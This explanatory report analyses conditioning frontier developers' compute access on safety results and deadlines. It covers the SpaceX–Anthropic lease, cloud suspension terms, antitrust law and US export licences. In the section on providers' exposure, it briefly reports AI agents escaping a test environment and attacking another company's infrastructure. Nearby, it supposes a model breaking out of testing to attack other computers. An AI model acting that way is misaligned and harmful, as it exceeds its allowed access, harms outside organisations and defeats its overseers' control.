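# Conditioning compute access on safety milestones and deadlines

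## Compute, its suppliers and what a condition on access consists of

Compute is the processing capacity on which developers train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in chips, chip-hours or the total number of arithmetic operations a job takes. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, need enormous amounts of it. Most of them rent it, and those that own their data centres still have to get the chips from a supplier. Either way, a supplier could withhold further chips or computing time until the developer has done some piece of safety work.

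Conditional access means that a supplier or a government grants, continues or expands a developer's access to compute only if the developer meets a stated condition. The condition may be a safety result, a deadline, or both. Combining them is the difficult case, because a deadline that keeps safety work moving might also lead developers to do it badly.

### Training, inference and the supply chain

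In training, a model learns from very large amounts of data as computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. In inference, the finished model computes an answer from a user's input. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular model gives so many answers that most AI compute goes to inference, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper cites an older estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

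Training still largely determines how capable a model can become. Over thirteen years, the compute used for notable AI systems grew by a factor of about 350 million, doubling roughly every six months. Researchers have found "scaling laws", fitted curves showing that a model's error falls fairly smoothly as its size, data and training compute rise. A developer that cannot get more chips will have trouble building its next model, so a condition on access to chips might have some influence on safety.

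The supply chain involves five kinds of business. The first is the chip designer. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs) when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A chip maker, usually TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates the chips. A data-centre operator houses them and provides power, cooling and network connections. A cloud firm, often the same company as the operator, rents out their processing time. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China, alongside many smaller "neoclouds" that buy GPUs and lease them. The last business is the AI developer. Some developers, including Google and Meta, own data centres, so a clause in a rental contract would miss much of their compute, though a condition on the sale of the chips might cover it.

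### Why compute is easier to govern than other inputs

Sastry and colleagues say compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms produce it. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about that healthy in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer work. The four properties are mostly matters of engineering, however, and a reader can check them one at a time.

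Large clusters are hard to hide. One that Amazon announced, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A cluster that size needs an industrial building and a lot of paperwork with the power company. However, an owner could put a data centre underground, and even when inspectors locate one, satellite images don't show what models it runs.

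Excluding someone from a chip is easier than excluding them from an algorithm. Whoever holds the chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, but nobody can take back an algorithm once a researcher has published it and others have downloaded the paper.

The number of operations in a training run can also be calculated from its chips. It equals the number of chips, times the operations per second each can do, times the fraction of that speed reached in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that, 100,000 chips do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. With 200,000 chips, the developer can finish the same run in about two weeks or do one twice as large in the original time.

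Few companies produce advanced chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only ASML builds them. A government that wants to influence the supply of advanced chips therefore has very few firms to deal with. Many more companies sell computing capacity, so a developer that one provider turns away can try others. Liquid Compute, a New York startup that is building an exchange for computing capacity, tracks more than 200 neoclouds, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

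A more basic limit is that compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given ability requires, and some specialised models need little. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Conditions on very large clusters can therefore address risks from very large models but will miss others.

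### How scarce compute is in late 2026

A refusal hurts a developer only if it cannot easily get the chips elsewhere, which depends on the state of the rental market. That market was very tight for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) likened the search for GPUs early in the year to booking seats on the last flight out. In the spring, the investor Tunguz (2026) put the rental price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, at $4.08 an hour, up 48% in two months. CoreWeave, a cloud firm that specialises in GPUs, had raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. The largest developers were affected too. OpenAI scaled back its video tool Sora to free capacity, and users of Anthropic's coding product ran into usage caps, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026).

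By October, cloud providers were asking for multiyear contracts with upfront payments often as high as 30%, and sometimes for a guarantor who would pay if the customer could not. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports these terms and a 60% rise over a year in the price of an H100 on a one-year contract. Supply is slow to respond, partly because AI servers need memory chips as well as processors. The research firm TrendForce expects memory supply to stay tight through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

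Prices then fell in November. Liquid Compute's index for the B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, dropped from $7.72 per GPU-hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese account of that story, an executive at an inference company said some multiyear rental prices had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks, and at one trading event for GPU contracts 59% of those attending wanted to sell and only 23% to buy.

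Several facts limit how much weight this evidence can bear. Some of the surplus arose because Washington had just tightened its export rules, and Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers were trying to place their capacity with American ones. The only source for the steepest falls is one executive. According to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, TechCrunch found on 3 December that the main rental indexes had stayed fairly stable, though the data come mostly from neoclouds and leave out much of what the giants do. And $7.19 is still 58% above the $4.55 that the same index showed a year earlier. In India, Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that GPU rental rates rose by 20 to 70% over the year and that growing firms are signing three-year lock-ins.

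Compute was probably still expensive in early December 2026 but no longer nearly impossible to find. This judgement applies only to the visible part of the market, since long private contracts cover most of the capacity. Prices also vary so much with the chip, the provider and the terms that S&P Global Energy began publishing daily reference prices only on 1 December. No public figures show what a customer would pay for 100,000 chips in one place, or how long it would wait for them.

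### An invented developer

Alder, a fictional frontier developer, rents 100,000 chips from one provider and wants 100,000 more to train its next model. It uses 60,000 of its current chips to serve customers and 40,000 for training, experiments and safety tests. Its size is plausible, since xAI was expanding from 200,000 GPUs to 555,000 in the spring of 2026.

If the new chips used as much power as H100s, they would draw about 128 megawatts before cooling, less than half of what Anthropic leased from Musk's SpaceX in May. If they were B300s at the late-November index price, they would cost about $6.3 billion a year. A buyer of that size would presumably negotiate a lower price. But even at half the index price, a three-year contract with 30% of the total due up front would require Alder to pay nearly $3 billion before the first chip runs.

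### The five parts of a condition

If the provider agrees to supply the chips on a safety condition, the two sides have to settle on a trigger, the evidence, a judge, a consequence and a timetable.

The trigger is the event that makes the condition apply. Here it could be the order itself, with any request beyond the first 100,000 chips requiring a review. It could also be a training run above some number of operations, or a test result showing that a model has reached a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. A model's abilities are closer to what people are worried about, but they are much harder to measure than orders and operations, which are easy to count.

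Alder must also produce evidence, which might be a set of test results or a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The provider can tell from its own records of chips, hours and network traffic how much Alder computes, but not whether the resulting model is safe. Evidence of safety has to come from Alder, or from someone Alder allows to examine the model.

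Somebody must then judge whether the evidence is good enough. The provider is the obvious candidate, but it would lose billions of dollars by refusing access. A government office or an outside assessor would lose less, but critics of one such scheme, licences for large-scale compute, object that it could shut out competitors and that the industry could capture the regulator. Heim and colleagues also discuss a more speculative arrangement in which several parties share control of a "start switch" through cryptographic signatures, so that none of them can launch a risky training run alone.

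The consequence is what Alder gains or loses from the verdict. If the provider withholds the new chips, Alder carries on as before with the old ones. If the provider switches off the old ones, it also cuts off blameless customers who rely on 60,000 of them. That penalty is far heavier, which makes the threat less believable. Milder options in between include delivering 25,000 chips at a time or allowing the new ones for inference only.

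The last part of the condition is a set of time limits, which cover when Alder may apply, how long the judge has to answer and when the offer lapses. They should also specify what happens if the judge has not answered by the due date, which is easy to forget. Silence could count as approval, in which case a slow judge lets Alder through, or as refusal, in which case a slow judge can end the project.

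An arrangement that lacks one of these parts may still be useful, but it may no longer be conditional access. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which his successor revoked in January 2025, had a trigger, a training run above 10^26 operations. It also required evidence, the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. But the order was a reporting rule, because developers had to share those results and no one's supply of chips depended on them.

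### Milestones, deadlines and waiting periods

Three different things can go by the loose name of a safety condition with a timetable, and Alder's contract could contain any of them.

A safety milestone is a defined safety result required before the next step. Alder has a right to its chips once an outside assessor accepts the safety case for the new model, whether that takes four months or fourteen.

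A deadline is a date after which an opportunity ends or a penalty begins. For example, the provider reserves the chips for Alder until 30 June 2027 and then offers them to another customer.

A waiting period is a minimum time that must pass before a step, however ready the developer is. Alder cannot use any new chips until 90 days after its request, even if its evidence was complete on the first day.

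If one contract contains all three and Alder makes its request on 1 January 2027, the waiting period ends on 1 April. Alder then receives the chips on 1 April or on the day the assessor accepts the safety case, whichever is later, if acceptance comes by 30 June. Acceptance on 15 February means chips on 1 April; acceptance on 20 May means chips on 20 May; acceptance on 1 July means no chips. Ten more days of testing in early March would therefore not delay delivery, but a one-day delay in acceptance from 30 June to 1 July would leave Alder with none of the chips it requested.

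The parties could leave the deadline out of the text, but in a tight market a pure milestone is likely to acquire an unwritten one. A provider that holds 100,000 chips idle for Alder forgoes about $17 million a day at the November index price. While other customers are waiting, it will not hold them for long unless somebody pays for the delay. The pressure should ease if the November surplus lasts.

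## Conditions in private compute contracts

Alder is fictional, but in May 2026 Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the chips it was leasing to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. SpaceX also owns xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which trains the competing Grok models. Musk's statement is probably the closest thing to a private safety condition on compute that has become public, but many claims about it go beyond what either company has documented.

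### The SpaceX–Anthropic lease

SpaceX and Anthropic announced the lease on 6 May. Anthropic would take all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Both sides had commercial reasons, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but its first-quarter revenue and usage grew 80-fold on an annualised basis. Musk had more chips than Grok's users needed and was about to take SpaceX public. SpaceX also had a technical reason, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It had run into signal delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

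The announcement gave no price. SpaceX disclosed in its share-offering documents on 20 May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came into service. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total. By SpaceX's final prospectus, the lease had grown to about 325,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus II, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. The full monthly fee works out at about $5.27 per chip-hour, compared with the $4.08 that Tunguz gave for Blackwell chips in the spring, although SpaceX's fee also covers other processors, storage and networking.

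It is less clear how long the lease binds the two companies. In late May, Musk called it a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day right to cancel, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. He may have been describing the same three-year deal as the filing, although The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treats his statement as a contradiction of it. In the final prospectus of 12 June, SpaceX wrote that either party could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months, which adds up to about 180 days. The May 2029 date would then be the end of the lease if neither company left early.

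By October the companies had enlarged the lease and delayed the earliest exit date. Anthropic's share-offering documents of 26 October put its spending at up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter that compares the two companies' filings, calculates that the companies could exit by early April and the end of May. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) puts the dates at the end of April and the end of June. The filings give only the month in which each no-notice period ends, which probably explains the difference.

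The relationship seemed stable in November, despite a rumour that the lease would not extend beyond mid-2027. The rumour came from an unconfirmed summary of an analysts' meeting that circulated on 11 November. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, and Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice. A week later he said at a conference that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, over thirty times the capacity of Colossus 1. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* notes that this was a forecast of demand and that Anthropic had announced no such contract.

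### What rests on Musk's post alone

Apart from Musk's 180 days, all the terms so far come from company announcements or securities filings, and a company that misleads investors in a filing can end up in court. The safety condition comes from Musk's posts on X, where he wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior people at Anthropic and "was impressed". He said SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies taking the right steps to make their systems good for humanity, but would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the posts. The press release contained no such condition, and neither Euronews (2026) nor Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, could establish whether the contract does.

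SpaceX did not publish the contract, so outsiders cannot settle the matter by reading it. In May, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share offerings, asked the company whether it had considered filing the agreements. SpaceX answered that they were ordinary business contracts, which a company has to file only if its business substantially depends on them. It argued that its business did not, because either party could leave on 90 days' notice and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

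This answer suggests that Musk's post may have described the ordinary exit right in grander terms. A landlord that can end a lease for any reason can also end it because the tenant's AI is dangerous, so the lease may contain no safety clause. Whether SpaceX has a separate safety right matters most while the lease is locked. If it does, it could presumably use that right in December 2026. If it has only the exit right, it must wait until January to give notice under the first agreement and then supply the chips for another 90 days.

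### The reclaim statement and the five parts of a condition

Musk's statement includes only two of the five parts, a trigger and a consequence, and both are vague. The ordinary exit right is much more precise, largely because a party can use it without proving anything.

| Part | Musk's reclaim statement | The exit right in the October filing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Actions that harm humanity", with no definition | None needed |
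| Evidence | Not stated | None needed |
| Judge | Not stated, presumably Musk | Each company decides for itself |
| Consequence | SpaceX takes back "the compute", with no amount stated | The agreement ends |
| Timetable | Not stated | 90 days' notice, from January or March 2027 |

A real incident shows how unclear the trigger is. In September 2025, months before the lease, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had manipulated its coding tool to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* takes the incident from the company's list of risks. Anthropic's AI took part in harmful actions, but people directed it, the victims were a few organisations rather than humanity, and Anthropic caught the intruders. If the same thing happened on SpaceX's chips in 2027, a lawyer could plausibly argue either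 that it met the trigger or that it didn't.

The only evidence Musk has mentioned is a week of conversations with Anthropic's staff. Three months earlier, he had called the company's AI "misanthropic and evil". He may have learned something important that week, but Anthropic can't plan its safety work around his next change of mind. Gene Munster, an investor Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and said the risk lay less in the provision than in "who's running the provision".

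Withdrawing compute could be too slow or too abrupt. When Musk discussed taking the chips back for SpaceX's own use, he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". That is sensible between businesses, but three more months of service would make little sense if an AI really were harming humanity. An immediate cut-off would hit blameless customers, as it would in Alder's case, and might interrupt Anthropic's own engineers as they worked on the fault. A better clause would probably let SpaceX stop new training runs within hours of a defined incident but keep the models that serve customers running under restrictions. SpaceX could restore full access once an assessor whom both companies had named in advance accepted the repair.

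The exit right has a different weakness. A safety condition changes a developer's behaviour by letting it secure chips through safe conduct. But if SpaceX can exit without giving a reason, Anthropic could do everything SpaceX asked on safety and still lose the capacity because SpaceX needed it for Grok. Anthropic therefore gains less by investing in safety than by finding other suppliers. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic has been finding them through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and places them in data centres that partners run for it.

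### What the other large deals reward

Most of Anthropic's compute comes on much firmer terms. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly can't be cancelled unless one party commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, and Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's figures for these commitments: $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. A provider could enforce a safety condition under such a contract only if the parties wrote it in as an obligation and agreed that missing it counts as a serious breach. No public information indicates that they have done so.

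Milestones are nevertheless common in the investments that accompany these purchases. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $20 billion more, tied to milestones. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, which reports these terms, does not indicate that any of the milestones concerns safety.

OpenAI's deals follow a similar pattern, at least as the companies first announced them. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a nonbinding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, made a firmer arrangement the following month, giving OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a cent each. OpenAI can buy the first portion once it deploys one gigawatt of AMD chips and the rest as its purchases rise to six gigawatts, provided that AMD's share price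 also reaches certain targets. Amazon's investment in February 2026 had two parts, $15 billion at the start and $35 billion on conditions not given in the announcement.

The Nvidia and AMD milestones create the opposite incentive to a safety condition because they reward OpenAI for bringing more compute into service. If OpenAI held back a gigawatt to finish its safety tests, it would lose part of the reward or at least wait longer for it. Nobody designed the milestones to discourage testing, but a safety milestone added to such a deal would have to compete with incentives worth tens of billions of dollars.

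Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI comes closest to a condition on the AI itself. Some of the companies' rights, including Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people at most valuable work. If OpenAI declared that it had, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. The condition concerned a capability rather than safety, and access to chips did not depend on the panel's verdict. Still, two companies with a great deal of money at stake agreed to let outsiders judge a contested question about an AI system, which suggests that they could do the same for a safety case.

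### What the clouds may already suspend

The standard terms for ordinary cloud customers let providers cut them off in some cases. Amazon's customer agreement has long allowed it to suspend an account immediately, on notice, if it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to anyone else, or could expose Amazon to liability. Google normally asks a customer to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy and may suspend service if the customer doesn't do so within 24 hours. In an emergency, it can suspend service immediately. Microsoft forbids hacking and malware on its cloud, and restricts uses in which a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury or severe environmental damage.

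These powers are broader than they seem. A model that broke out of a test and attacked other companies' computers would breach nearly any acceptable-use policy, so the provider would not need a clause about humanity. But the standard terms cover only harm that is happening or looks imminent. A developer that trains a dangerous model without testing it does not breach them unless the model does something harmful during training. Developers that spend $100 billion also negotiate their own contracts, which can narrow the standard powers and are not public.

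### Providers that are also rivals

SpaceX trains Grok, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft build their own models. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Google, Amazon and Microsoft as its investors, competitors and customers. It also warns that cloud firms could favour their own products, including in access to computing capacity.

A provider could use safety as a pretext for reclaiming compute it wants for itself. SpaceX acknowledged in its prospectus that it has to balance a customer's needs against its own, such as training Grok 5 at Colossus II, and Musk has said that SpaceX might want the chips back "if compute gets super tight". If Grok were short of compute in 2027, Claude were implicated in a cyberattack, and SpaceX reclaimed the chips, outsiders could not tell whether the shortage or the attack was the reason, and SpaceX's managers might not be sure either. Other developers would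 learn that they can lose their chips after an unlucky incident if the provider happens to need them, and they might become less willing to report incidents.

But a provider may also be too lenient. SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion, to an unnamed "Customer B". Bloomberg reported that this customer is Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. SpaceX's finance chief said in October that new computing capacity was paying for itself in under a year. A company with that much to lose will look hard for reasons to believe that a safety problem is minor. Giving the judgement to someone who neither sells the compute nor trains a rival model would address both this concern and the suspicion that a provider is using safety as a pretext.

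Conditions in a compute contract also don't bind the provider's own use of its hardware. SpaceX can threaten to take Colossus 1 from Anthropic, but Grok uses SpaceX's own Colossus II, which no outside provider can take away.

### Whether a provider's own exposure is enough

One argument for trusting providers anyway is that they have a business interest in careful customers, because a disaster would hurt them too. An out-of-control AI agent running on a provider's servers may reach that provider's own network first. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Victims might also sue the provider. And if a government shut Anthropic down after a catastrophe, SpaceX would lose about a third of its revenue.

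The argument is sound but incomplete, because a provider bears only part of the damage from a disaster. Let *C* be what the provider loses by pausing a customer, *L* its own loss if a disaster happens, and *d* the amount by which the pause lowers the probability of disaster. Financially, the provider should pause the customer only if *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. At the full SpaceX rate, a three-month pause forgoes $9.3 billion in rent. Suppose a disaster would cost the provider $100 billion and the world $2 trillion, both invented figures. The pause is then financially worthwhile for the provider only if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 9.3 percentage points. If the pause also cost the world $9.3 billion, it would be worthwhile for the world at about half a point. Between those two thresholds, the provider does better financially by leaving the chips running, although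 the world would be better off with the pause.

Two adjustments have opposite effects on the provider's incentive to insist on safety. If SpaceX is right that it could easily find other customers, and its chips sit idle for only one month, *C* falls to $3.1 billion and the threshold to 3.1 points. Being able to replace a customer quickly makes the threat more believable, though the November surplus makes a replacement harder to find. The other adjustment concerns *d*. If the paused developer moves the work to another provider, the pause hardly changes the probability of disaster. Anthropic could not move everything overnight, but the SpaceX lease is only about 13% of the $900.9 billion in total commitments that it disclosed in November. A single provider therefore has a weak reason to insist on safety even when it cares about it, and a natural solution would be for all the large providers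 to insist together.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree on a condition

US law treats a joint refusal to do business with a customer very differently from a refusal by one company. A company acting alone may generally choose its customers and set its terms, with exceptions for monopolists, a principle the Supreme Court stated in 1919 in *United States v. Colgate*. Amazon would probably be within its rights to decide on its own to rent large clusters only to developers with an accepted safety case. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to do so, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", would apply.

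Courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. The law firm Holland & Knight, in an analysis of pacing agreements between AI developers, describes two ways courts decide what is unreasonable. Some agreements, including price fixing, bid rigging and naked output restrictions, are illegal per se, meaning that the court does not consider their actual effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. The choice of test usually decides the case. Holland & Knight thinks that even a compelling safety justification would be unlikely to save a pacing agreement that a court saw as a naked output restriction.

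Their analysis concerns developers that agree to slow down, but the reasoning also applies to providers. If Alder's provider and its three largest competitors agreed not to rent anyone more than 100,000 chips without an accepted safety case, Alder could call this a group boycott, a joint refusal to deal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court reserved per se treatment of such refusals mainly for groups that have market power or control something their competitors need. The large cloud providers plausibly fit both descriptions, and since they also train models, some of the developers they turned away would be their competitors.

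The providers would answer that they wanted to prevent disasters and that any developer could qualify by doing the safety work. The fact that any developer could qualify might well persuade a court to use the rule of reason, but the safety defence is weaker than it sounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Providers would be making almost the same argument if they defended their pact by claiming that a competitive market in compute produces dangerous AI.

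The legal risk depends heavily on the form of the agreement. Holland & Knight distinguish an agreement to jointly slow capability development from one to fund safety research together while each company sets its own schedule. Providers could likewise share the cost of a good safety test, publish it, and decide independently whether to require it. This is much safer legally, but a developer that fails the test could still use a provider that doesn't require it.

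Existing law offers partial protection from antitrust liability. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research and production ventures, and ventures that notify the government face ordinary damages instead of triple ones. Bodies that write technical standards get similar treatment, though the companies taking part in them do not. A joint safety test would fit this law fairly well, but an agreement to withhold chips from whoever fails it would not. Providers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to sue. Such a letter would not stop a private lawsuit, and a developer that had just lost its chips would have a strong reason to bring one.

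Providers would need an act of Congress to be fully protected from antitrust liability. A narrow exemption could name the kind of condition it covers, require an independent judge, keep prices and customer lists out of the discussions, and expire after a few years unless renewed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for something similar in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes that developers coordinate on capability limits and perhaps on training compute. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Musk joined his call for pacing the same day, so SpaceX might be willing to take part. A government could also impose the condition itself, as it already does with some export licences, and providers would then not need to agree among themselves.

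## Government licences that attach conditions to compute

An export licence is official permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues these licences for advanced chips. Nvidia and a few other US companies design most of these chips, so a buyer that BIS refuses will have trouble finding another lawful supplier.

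An export licence works much like the condition in Alder's contract. Regulations list the chips, destinations and uses that trigger the licence requirement. The seller submits evidence, BIS judges it, and a refusal stops the shipment. BIS announces in advance how it will review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it will almost certainly refuse, while under "case-by-case review" the outcome is open.

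The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also make approval depend on the seller's conduct. Its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, opened case-by-case review for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which predates the Blackwell generation. The seller has to check that restricted users won't reach the chips remotely, and it may send China no more than half the volume it supplies to US customers.

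### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's most ambitious condition on compute took effect on 19 November 2026. Since October 2023, sellers had needed a licence to export the most advanced chips for entities headquartered in China, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on chips owned by others. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The new rule requires a licence if the seller knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance.

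Total processing performance, or TPP, is BIS's measure of a chip's power. It equals the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second at its peak, in trillions, times two (each step counts as two operations), times the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual figures. National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

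| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

These are small numbers by frontier standards. At the late-November index price, 223 B300s would rent for about $14 million a year. If the 100,000 chips that Alder wants were B300s, they would be about 450 times the threshold. At the speed assumed for Alder's chips, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, at less than half of what a buyer could have imported each year without a licence under the previous administration's rule.

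Suppose a German data centre orders 2,000 B300s and plans to rent 300 of them to the Berlin office of a Chinese company. Those 300 have an aggregate TPP of 16.2 million, so the supplier needs a licence. If the company rented only 200, the total would be 10.8 million and the new control would not apply. Putting 100 of the 300 chips in Poland would not avoid the licence requirement if the two sites work as a single pool, because the rule adds together what it calls linked data centres. Renting through a German intermediary would not avoid it either. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one.

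The supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

If the German operator rents the Chinese company only 200 chips at first and adds 100 in 2028, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its authorisation. The operator is responsible for this even if it had no part in importing the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers who ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty. The condition therefore still applies after the sale, although BIS has to find out that the use has changed.

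Operators already renting this much compute to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. This is a deadline in the sense used for Alder, but an awkward one, because operators must have the licence by then and a pending application appears to leave them no better off than a refusal. WilmerHale notes that the duty falls on operators that provide "significant" computing power without defining the word, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January, so operators may have to apply before they know whether it will change. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators without a licence face restrictions on future exports, which would deprive them of new chips but not of those they already run.

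### A test of nationality and ownership

The November rule applies based on where a customer has its headquarters and who owns it, not on whether its models are safe. It restricts companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A Chinese company triggers the licence requirement at 223 B300s even if it has an excellent safety record, whereas this control would not apply to an American company that rented 100,000 of them in Germany and trained a dangerous model without any testing. The control also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

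The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement again depends on nationality, as recipients with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule's one exemption based on how the compute is used covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement. But the exemption doesn't require anyone to show that the system is safe.

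The Commerce Department said the rule was meant to stop buyers from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Still, the rule is useful to anyone designing a safety condition, because it counts compute across sites and makes suppliers look beyond their direct customers. A government could keep both features but have suppliers check whether a customer's next model is safe instead of who owns the customer. Safety would be much harder to check, because company records usually show ownership and there is no register of which models are safe.

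### The tiered draft and the Gulf deals

US officials have tried several other conditions. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 promised large clusters of chips to "responsible foreign entities" that accepted safety and security measures. Companies could also apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) says that holders of the broadest version had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally rescinded it. The rescission also removed a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, the part of the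 export rules that dealt most directly with models.

In March 2026 the press reported a draft replacement that sorted chip exports into tiers, with heavier conditions for larger purchases, but the draft never became a rule. The tiers would have matched the burden to the amount of compute. The November rule has a single threshold, so a purchase of 223 B300s is subject to the same questions as a purchase of 100,000.

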